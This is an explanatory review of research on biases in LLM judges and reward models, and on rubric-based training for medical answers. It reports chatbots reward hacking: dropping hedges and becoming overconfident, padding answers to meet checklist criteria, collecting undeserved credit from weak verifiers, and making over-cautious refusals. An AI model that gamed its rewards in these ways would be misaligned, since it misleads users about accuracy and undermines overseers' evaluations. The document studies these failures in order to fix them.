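Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested more surface cues on both LLM judges and reward models. They distinguish judgement errors, where the judge lacks the knowledge to spot a mistake, from judgement biases, where something irrelevant changes the verdict.

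The JudgeBiasBench test starts with pairs of answers that people have already ranked. A language model adds a cue to the worse answer and removes it from the better one, changing as little else as possible. A stronger model then checks that the better answer is still better. The test measures the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

Seven of the twelve biases concern the wording or formatting of an answer. The examples below come from the researchers' illustration, in which the worse answer contains the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The percentages come from the full test.

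| Cue | In the false answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Skywork-V2, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | mentions a "detailed examination" of the decimals | 66.0% | 11.2% | 30.5% | 15.5% |
| Authority | cites an invented book on numbers | 28.2% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Beauty (formatting) | has a bold heading and bold result | 41.1% | 22.1% | 13.7% | 20.4% |
| Assertiveness | begins with "Undoubtedly" | 35.3% | 5.9% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
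| Sycophancy | tells a mistaken user "You are absolutely correct" | 39.7% | 8.1% | 14.8% | 13.7% |
| Sentiment | calls the result "wonderful and exciting" | 22.3% | 5.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Concreteness | adds decimal places and a made-up difference | 45.5% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 7.9% |

Judges improved a great deal between GPT-3.5 and the 2025 models, the newest tested. Invented references and false precision worked well on GPT-3.5 but rarely on the later models. Length and formatting remained the most effective of the seven cues. Chatbot Arena's style control has covered both since 2024, so these biases have persisted despite being known for years.

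A judge's ordinary accuracy doesn't predict how well it resists these cues. An Allen Institute reward model and the Llama-based Skywork model both ranked about 83% of the original pairs correctly. Across the biases that apply to reward models, the changes overturned 23.3% of the Allen Institute model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the Skywork model's.

The percentages for the strongest judges probably overstate their bias, because rewriting an answer makes small changes that can change a close verdict in either direction. Across all twelve types, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 wrong ones became correct, although the cues should have pushed the other way. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the counts were 288 and 243, a difference that just misses statistical significance (p = 0.056). GPT-3.5's changes were much too one-sided to be explained this way, with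 1,087 verdicts becoming wrong and 118 becoming correct.

### Switching off neurons

Developers who can't afford millions of curated pairs have cheaper options. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change the reward model only while it is scoring. They look for neurons, the individual units inside the model, whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model scores an answer, they replace those neurons' values with their medians over 500 examples. This is meant to estimate how the model would score two answers if they had the same amount of each feature.

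In one example, a well-formatted answer claims that leaves change colour because of an "autumn hormone", which doesn't exist. The reward model FsfairX scored it at −3.03, slightly above a short correct answer at −3.05. With the neurons held fixed, the false answer fell to −3.13, below the correct one at −3.06.

The overall gains on RM-Bench were small. GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, improved from 45.7% to 47.6% on the hard pairings, while FsfairX fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The method changed about 21,000 neurons in GRM but only 1,900 in the larger FsfairX, which may be why it had so little effect on that model.

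Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that the neuron method hardly changed the easy scores, whereas methods that correct only for length tend to lower them. One such method raised FsfairX's hard score to 80.1% but cut its easy score from 88.4% to 59.6%, so the model now favoured the plainer answer. But a simple penalty of 0.001 points per character gave a higher overall average than the neuron method on both reward models.

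The neuron method did better when the researchers used GRM to choose training pairs for a Llama chatbot. Judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the chatbot won 50.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, against 47.5% with the unmodified GRM. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, and its answers were no shorter. The length penalty shortened answers by about a quarter and gave a higher adjusted win rate (44.5%) but a lower unadjusted one (40.2%).

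### Editing the final layer

BiasReducer, described by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, changes only the last step of the reward model, in which it multiplies its internal numbers h by a list of weights w and adds up the results to get the score. For each named attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, the method finds a direction C in which h changes along with the attribute. It then reduces the weights in that direction:

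new w = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

With λ = 1, this edit has the same effect on the score as Fein and colleagues' projection if both use the same direction. BiasReducer differs in how it finds the directions and chooses which edits to make. It learns each direction from natural differences between answers and from controlled rewrites, such as lengthened and shortened versions. It limits λ so that accuracy on ordinary preference pairs falls by no more than a set amount. Given a new set of answers, it estimates which attributes affect the scores most and applies the corresponding edits, without needing to know which answers are better.

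The average hard score of five reward models on RM-Bench rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, twice the gain from a method that retrained the same models. Accuracy on JudgeBiasBench rose by 6.9 points. The largest gain, 18.0 points, was on a set of Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicted with the voters' choice.

All three tests favour a model that resists style, so a reward model that had learned to dislike long or confident answers could also have improved its scores. Liu, Miao and colleagues provide some evidence that this didn't happen. They trained chatbots with one of the edited reward models, and an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated their answers less padded and less sycophantic, and about equal in quality.

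### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues go back to the preference data and change how much each pair counts. They first train a reward model as usual, then sample many slightly different versions of it. For each training pair, they calculate its *susceptibility*, which estimates how giving the pair more weight would change the model's errors on a group of test questions:

susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

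Here φ is the loss (the training penalty) on the test group, ℓ is the loss on the training pair, and L is the average loss over all training pairs. If versions that do unusually well on the pair also tend to do well on the hard pairings, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. Giving the pair more weight should then reduce errors on the hard pairings. Wang and colleagues set a target of better scores on the hard pairings and worse scores on the easy ones, calculated the training-pair weights that should achieve it, and trained a new reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

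| Repair | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons held at typical values | GRM 2B | 86.7% → 86.2% | 71.5% → 71.9% | 45.7% → 47.6% |
| Neurons held at typical values | FsfairX | 88.4% → 89.0% | 75.7% → 75.7% | 49.8% → 49.0% |
| BiasReducer | average of five | – | – | 52.5% → 60.8% |
| Reweighting, by difficulty | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
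| Reweighting, by difficulty and subject | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 82.0% | 70.6% → 71.2% | 42.4% → 52.6% |

Reweighting by difficulty gave the largest gain on the hard pairings, 14.2 points, but lowered the score on the easy pairings by almost as much. The gap between the easy and hard scores shrank from 45 points to 17, while the normal score barely changed. The loss on the easy pairings isn't necessarily a fault, because part of the original score there came from style.

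The method used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so its gains there come partly from fitting the weights to the test. On RewardBench 2, which was not used to choose them, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, or by 4.3 in the version that also took subject into account. One practical advantage of the weights is that anyone can inspect them. When the simpler version became much worse at harmless questions that sound alarming, Wang and colleagues traced most of the decline to a small class of training pairs. Weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also worked for smaller and larger versions of Gemma.

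The normal score limits how far any of these repairs can raise the hard score. A reward model that picks the correct answer in 70% of evenly matched pairs can reach about 70% on the hard ones by ignoring style. To go higher, it has to get better at judging correctness or favour plain answers. The curated data behind Skywork-Reward-V2 improved the normal and hard scores together, which none of the three repairs did to any real extent. The repairs also act on cues that someone has named or that a benchmark measures, and suppressing one cue can push a chatbot in training towards another.

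## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The simplest way to correct a reward that favours long answers is to subtract points for each extra word. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot with such a penalty. Its answers became shorter, but it also got more trivia questions wrong while expressing slightly more confidence. This is *bias substitution*, in which removing one surface cue from a reward pushes the model towards another during training.

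### Twelve training runs

Lamparth and colleagues started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained as an assistant. The Llama-based Skywork-V2 reward model, which had done well on RM-Bench, scored its answers. The training method, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average of four answers to the same prompt. Before that comparison, the researchers replaced each score R with

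R′ = R − λ × tokens/100

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, so one of the three settings is a control without any penalty. Four random seeds for each setting gave twelve runs of 600 steps.

At λ = 8, the penalty lowers an answer's score by 4 points relative to one that is 50 tokens shorter. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer answer would have to win 98% of comparisons with the shorter one before the penalty to tie with it afterwards. At λ = 4, the difference is 2 points and the longer answer would have to win 88%.

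After training, the chatbots answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, they had to give their best guess and the probability that it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the guesses against reference answers.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
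| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 the stated confidence would be useless for spotting wrong answers. All four trivia measures changed significantly at λ = 8, while the changes at λ = 4 were near or below the threshold for significance.

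Without a penalty, the chatbot claimed 80% confidence and got 56% right, a gap of 24 points. With the stronger penalty, it claimed 84% confidence and got 41% right, a gap of 43 points. The gap grew mainly because the chatbot got worse at trivia without becoming less confident. The control runs showed no such decline, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, caused it. A developer who looked only at length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

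### Why a shorter answer may sound surer

Length and confidence are each somewhat correlated with quality, so reward models learn to favour both. Expressions of doubt add length, so removing them makes an answer both shorter and more confident.

Suppose a chatbot isn't sure when the Eiffel Tower lost its record. The correct answer with a hedge, "I think it was 1930, when the Chrysler Building overtook it, but I'm not certain", takes about 20 tokens, and the wrong answer, "1931", takes about four. At λ = 8, the length penalty starts the correct answer 1.3 points behind. Fein's earlier tests showed that reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower regardless of length, so training now discourages hedges in two ways.

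Once a penalty removes the reward for length, training can still raise the score through any other cue that the reward model favours. An independent audit cited by Lamparth and colleagues tested 17 features and found ten that this same reward model favoured and an LLM judge disfavoured. They included triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from a named official. The cue a chatbot exploits probably depends on the model, the reward and the prompts. When Miao and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of penalty with other models, the remaining reward hacking consisted of over-cautious refusals.

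A length penalty might also encourage flattery, because flattering answers can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than other answers. In the training experiment, however, the chatbots did not become significantly more or less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected.

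The hedging explanation is plausible but untested. Nobody checked whether the reward model gave extra points for confidence in the trained chatbots' own answers. The trivia test also measured confidence as a percentage, which isn't the same as a confident tone in ordinary conversation. Dropping hedges explains the higher confidence better than the lower accuracy, since stating a guess flatly doesn't make it less likely to be right.

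More refusals might account for some of the lost accuracy, because the grader would presumably mark them wrong, and Lamparth and colleagues did not count them. They think an increase in refusals is unlikely, partly because the grader used reference answers, but using reference answers wouldn't stop refusals from lowering the score. The rise in stated confidence is better evidence against an increase in refusals.

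The experiment was also limited to one small chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts. The four runs at λ = 8 gave an uncertain estimate of trivia accuracy, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. The penalty was severe given that training without it had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. Training capped answers at 256 tokens, which left them little room to grow. A larger model with a gentler penalty might lose much less.

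### Five things a repair can do

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by its effects on the chatbot trained with it. They check whether real quality rose or fell, and whether any surface cue other than the targeted one changed.

| Real quality | Other cues stayed the same | Another cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
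| Fell | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Overcorrection can have two causes. The penalty may be too strong, so that a weaker one would improve the chatbot, or the cue may carry so much useful information that even a weak penalty does harm. A developer can find out which by testing several strengths between zero and the full correction.

If we take trivia accuracy as the measure of real quality, the chatbot at λ = 8 is a case of harmful substitution. That label depends on the four-point rise in confidence being real. If the rise is noise, the result is overcorrection, although the chatbot is just as bad at trivia either way.

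### Why a fixed set of answers can't tell them apart

Reward model benchmarks such as RM-Bench use prewritten answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a set of such answers can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses a simple imaginary case in which three numbers describe each answer. For illustration, these can be its length, confidence and accuracy. The reward model adds all three, but only accuracy reflects real quality. The repair subtracts length, leaving confidence plus accuracy. In the test set the three numbers vary independently, so the repaired reward no longer depends on length and passes any check for length bias.

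Now several chatbots train on this repaired reward. They differ only in how length goes together with confidence and accuracy in their own answers before training. Under the usual objective, average reward minus β times the KL penalty, taking length out of the reward changes the chatbot's average confidence by

−Cov(length, confidence)/β

and its average accuracy by the same expression with accuracy in place of confidence. The covariance is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. With β = 1, and 0.1 for a value that the proof only requires to be small and positive, the results are:

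| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, accuracy) | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

All five rows use the same reward model, repair and test set, so every benchmark score is the same across rows. But the repair, which removes the reward for length, makes a chatbot more accurate only if its longer answers tend to be less accurate, and does harm if they tend to be more accurate.

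Confidence falls in the substitution row, although it rose in the experiment. The classification counts a change in either direction, and the proof still holds if the first covariance is changed to −0.5, which makes confidence rise by 0.5. The formula also doesn't contain the weight that the reward model puts on confidence. In this simple case, confidence changes only because it is correlated with length in the chatbot's own writing, so the description of training as shifting from one cue to another is less precise than the mathematics.

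Benchmarks still have some value despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models of varying quality, in which a model's benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the performance of the chatbot trained on it. The proof also relies on a test set that differs from the chatbot's own answers. A developer could instead collect the chatbot's answers before training and estimate the result of training by giving more weight to those that the reward favours. This estimate fails if training leads to answers that the chatbot rarely wrote before, and a warning would be most useful in that case.

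### Testing the trained chatbot

Testing the chatbot after training avoids the problem because it measures the two changes that define the outcome. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this testing is sufficient, though the result follows almost directly from their definitions. They recommend training from at least two starting models and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

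Real quality is hard to measure without reference answers, because an LLM judge reintroduces its own biases about presentation. The list of cues is also never complete. A chatbot could start inventing quotations while the length, confidence and sycophancy of its answers stay the same.

A test that takes less compute is to have the repaired reward model choose the best of many answers. Lamparth and colleagues did this with five reward models and 64 answers per prompt. One repair they tested, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), estimates how scores rise with length across a collection of answers and subtracts that trend. On a set of general prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones the reward model chooses between, the average strength rose slightly,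 from 0.10 to 0.12. Three Skywork models went from preferring longer answers to preferring shorter ones. On school mathematics, the accuracy of the answers chosen by the Allen Institute's reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The projection method by Fein and colleagues did better on the general prompts. It weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models. The chosen answers won slightly more than half of comparisons with the originals for four of the models, but only 46.2% for the Allen Institute model. The comparison between methods may favor the projection, because Fein is an author of both papers and the team ran the rival method with a single untuned setting.

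Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on removing bias from rewards, and none had the evidence needed to establish success. Five, including the two the team had re-tested, had at least one setting in which quality fell. Twelve reported better chatbots but did not measure enough other cues to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not measure or isolate the repair's effect on a chatbot's quality. One of these was by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who reweighted training pairs and trained reward models but no chatbot. None of the 30 measured confidence in the chatbot's answers after the repair.

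One of the five had also used a length penalty, in a version of DPO. Park and colleagues (2024) found that their chatbot's summaries won about 56% of comparisons with reference summaries before the penalty and about 45% after it. They said the drop was not statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was, but each setting had only one training run.

### Telling a chatbot to be brief

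Many companies shorten answers without training the model, by adding an instruction such as "answer briefly", and this can also make a chatbot less accurate. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based on satirical articles and similar sources as part of *Phare*, a set of safety tests from the French company Giskard. In one question, they asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. No country had such a plan, but a model could answer "Italy" and describe a secret agreement between the two governments.

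Some prompts only told the model to answer questions, while others asked it to be brief or to use "a few words". Three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether each reply had presented the satire as fact. Asking for brevity reduced resistance to false information by up to 20%. The effect was statistically significant in 11 of the 17 models, but not in the other six, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

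In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the results, Dora (2025) explains that a good rebuttal usually needs more words than an invented answer. Length can't be the whole reason, since the judges also accepted a reply saying that the model knew of no such event, which takes one short sentence. The instruction may also imply that a short, direct answer exists. Someone who asks "which country?" and wants a few words seems to expect the name of a country.

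The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better at refuting false claims put to them directly but no better at handling false assumptions hidden in a question. It does not report a new test of short answers, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

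### Models that write more when they are unsure

Models can also write longer answers when they are unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, studied *verbosity compensation*, in which a model told to be concise writes an answer that could be shorter without losing meaning. They asked 14 models for the shortest possible answers to questions whose correct answer was at most three tokens long, and counted any answer over three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o was verbose 29% of the time on average.

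Some of the extra words hid the lack of an answer. One model, asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, replied that the dataset was very large. Another, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, when the correct answer was bunny costumes. Other verbose answers repeated the question or added details and formatting.

Verbose answers contained a smaller share of the correct answer's words, by about 12 percentage points on average, even though longer answers have more chances to include them. Models were also more uncertain when they gave verbose answers. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty from the probabilities that open models gave to their own words, and from how much closed models' answers varied when the same question was repeated. Hard questions probably cause both the extra words and the mistakes. If so, cutting the words would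 hide the difficulty without improving the answer. A limit of three tokens is also far from ordinary conversation, where a few extra words seldom mean anything.

Zhang and colleagues treated an overly long answer from a small model as a warning sign and had a stronger model answer the question instead. On questions about research papers, having GPT-4o redo Mistral 7B's long answers cut the share of verbose answers from 64% to 17%, lower than the 32% for GPT-4o alone.

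### What a criterion for brevity should reward

Counting tokens is an easy way to enforce "be concise", but it doesn't distinguish padding from content the reader may badly need. A correction of the user's mistake or an admission of doubt is counted the same way as a repetition of the user's question.

A better criterion would reward answers that contain only what the reader needs, but applying it requires knowing what matters in the answer. Deleting "I'm not certain" doesn't change the stated date when the Eiffel Tower was surpassed, but it removes the reader's only sign that the date needs checking. Adding a second criterion that rewards doubt would give a chatbot another cue to exploit, since it could hedge every answer, including correct ones.

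When a question has a reference answer, a developer could give the brevity bonus only to correct answers. Wrong answers would also have to lose points, as they do on AA-Omniscience, and confident wrong answers would have to lose more than hedged ones. For most other questions, someone would first have to find out whether the short answer was true.

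## Medical and science models trained on rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, that makes an answer easier to check by stating what it should contain. During training, a language model called the *verifier* decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Developers use rubrics in subjects such as medicine, where many questions have better and worse answers but no answer that a program can match against a key.

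### From one score to a checklist

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe rubrics as a middle way between automatic checks, which suit mathematics and code, and reward models, which tend to pick up length and formatting. An LLM judge that scores answers out of ten has to decide for itself what counts. A rubric settles that in advance, and anyone can read it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

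reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer is short and correct, and the other is long and includes a wrong dose.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the drug interaction | 3 | met | met |
| Lists three symptoms | 3 | not met | met |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 2 | met | met |
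| Uses headings | 1 | not met | met |
| Every dose is correct | 1 | met | not met |
| **Reward** | | **0.6** | **0.9** |

Training on this rubric would favour the answer with the wrong dose. The short answer would win only if the dose criterion had a weight above 4, the combined weight of the symptom list and the headings. In a weighted sum, meeting enough other criteria can offset a dangerous error.

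Rubrics still worked better than a single score in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI. In one of them, they trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, and tested it on 1,000 others. The training runs differed in what the judge had in front of it:

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
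| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone produced about two thirds of the full gain. HealthBench grades with rubrics, so part of the improvement may come from practice at satisfying them. On a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over training with scores out of ten was at most 7%. In these runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Adding up separate verdicts on each item did somewhat worse, although it makes the reward easier to inspect.

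One of the published rubrics is for a question about a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood, who needs sodium bicarbonate over the next four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Six criteria, with weights adding up to 22, cover points including the formula, the calculation, the safe dose and the reason for caution. The seventh is a "pitfall" with a weight of −1, for answers that give the full amount without mentioning the risk. A model can avoid this penalty by adding a warning, so even the pitfall mostly rewards saying more, and none of the seven criteria would penalise an invented side effect.

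### How far physicians agree

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. Some criteria subtract points for false or harmful content. An answer's score is the points it earns, minus any penalties, divided by the total positive points available. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar test in Chinese, reports that GPT-4.1 alone grades HealthBench answers and that HealthBench's developers checked its grading against that of physicians.

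Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts. It measured agreement as macro-F1, which averages how well two graders match on "met" and on "not met". The models scored about 80 out of 100, which the paper describes as within the range for human graders on HealthBench and a similar test. If the two verdicts were equally common, the models and experts would differ on roughly one criterion in five.

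*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that disagreement depended mostly on the particular case, and little on the individual physician or specialty. Missing information in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A physician who doesn't know the patient's age, for instance, may have to guess whether the advice is suitable. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, so supplying it would leave most of the disagreement in place.

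It's also unclear how much physicians' involvement improves training. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a model trained on physician-revised rubrics beat one trained on the automatic drafts on six of seven measures. Gunjal and colleagues found no such advantage for human-written rubrics over model-written ones when the model writing them had a reference answer to work from. The reference answer may supply much of the expertise that a physician would add.

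A newer version of the test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases built on questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the newer version's scoring adjusts for the length of the answer. The original version's scoring does not.

### Credit for things an answer doesn't say

A rubric can fail because the verifier misapplies it or because the rubric itself rewards the wrong answer. Mahmoud and colleagues, a Scale AI team that includes Gunjal, separated these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct twice on each subject, once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. They used 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models.

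The weak verifier was GPT-4o mini, which is cheap enough to grade every answer during training. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers checked both against a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

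Every 25 training steps, they looked for criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated

wrong new credit = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger versions of the chatbot, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise in medicine with the weak verifier.

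The 65% refers only to new credits. Late in training, when the chatbot has learned most of what it can from a rubric, mistakes will make up more of the new credits. By the panel's scores, the chatbot did improve at first. Its scores on medical prompts rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's scores kept rising. The score on HealthBench, which played no part in this training, followed a similar pattern, rising from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and falling to 27.7% by the end. With the strong verifier, it finished at 31.6%.

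Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and had a language model sort them by the reason for the mistake. Three kinds came up about equally often:

- **Accepting part of a requirement (36%).** One criterion asked for at least three items, each with an explanation, and the verifier accepted several examples without the explanations.
- **Reading in what the answer leaves out (35%).** A criterion asked for a recommendation and the reason for it. The verifier found the recommendation and gave full credit, although the reason was missing.
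- **Matching the topic instead of the claim (29%).** One medical criterion requires the statement that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A verifier making this mistake would accept a general remark that pregnancy changes the blood.

The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

In a medical example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the chatbot to ask where the patient lived. The chatbot only said that guidelines differ between regions and gave no schedule, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

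To test how common this is, they took 1,000 credited answers and had GPT-5.5 delete the content needed to meet one criterion. GPT-4o mini still gave credit for that criterion 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini did so 70% of the time. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two judges gave credit 93% and 95% of the time. So the required content did affect the verdict, but much less than it should have. Some deletions may have been incomplete, and some of the original credits may have been wrong, so the true failure rate could be lower.

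The panel also makes mistakes. Against the experts' labels, its three members had macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81, and even its unanimous verdicts scored only about 80. The strong verifier scored 80 and the weak one about 75. Some of the wrong credits in the strong verifier's runs may therefore be the panel's mistakes, but a fixed rate of panel error couldn't explain the rise under the weak verifier.

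Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the chatbot's instructions, have it write answers, and measure how probable it finds those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the chatbot learns to write what it would write if shown the rubric. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing around the middle of training, close to when the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could stop training at that point. But the gap only measures how well the chatbot has learned the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric's criteria are wrong.

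### A strong verifier can still reward worse answers

Replacing the weak verifier removed most of the wrong credits, but it didn't make the medical model better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with the strong verifier against the original model on 500 prompts. The three frontier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without the rubric.

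The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Quality declined less in science, where the model trained with the strong verifier still lost to the original overall but won 37.6% of comparisons.

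These judges, however, had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Two of their ratings, for conciseness and relevance, penalise padding. The experiment therefore compares a rubric that mostly rewards inclusion with criteria that favour accuracy and brevity. The judges' criteria are probably closer to what a patient needs, but no patients or physicians compared the answers.

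The rating for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors. An answer with one or two errors gets about 5, and one with five or more gets 1, whatever its length. In a separate analysis of 200 prompts, the researchers counted true and false claims at eight points in training. Answers that met more of the criteria for included content tended to make more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the share of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). The chatbot seems to have become less accurate mainly by making more claims. The extra errors still matter, because a wrong dose is dangerous however many true statements accompany it.

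### Why the lists favour inclusion

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the kind of criteria rubrics contain. A response meets a *presence-based criterion* by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and an *absence-based criterion* by avoiding something, such as a false claim or irrelevant material. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. The invented rubric for the two medicines has almost the same balance, with 9 of its 10 points for things to include.

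| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

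Disclaimers improved most, probably because the same sentence about consulting a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Overall, scores on presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while scores on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

An expert can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant thing that a chatbot might add. One of HealthBench's penalties applies when an answer lists a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. The physician who wrote that penalty had to anticipate the mistake, and the penalty doesn't cover any other errors.

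A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers every factual error, but the verifier has to find the errors itself, which is the task that rubrics were supposed to make easier. *ExecRubrics* (2026) similarly criticises criteria like "does not overstate certainty" as too vague to apply without further judgement. Specific prohibitions are easy to check but incomplete. Companies that write broad principles instead of checklists avoid that gap, but their principles are hard to check.

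The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Length, the number of claims and presence-based scores rose together during training, but several other causes could have contributed. Testing the explanation would require changing the balance of the criteria, training again and seeing whether the answers improve, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work. They also ran each setting only once. Models wrote the rubrics, sorted the criteria and judged the answers, so the same blind spots could affect all three steps.

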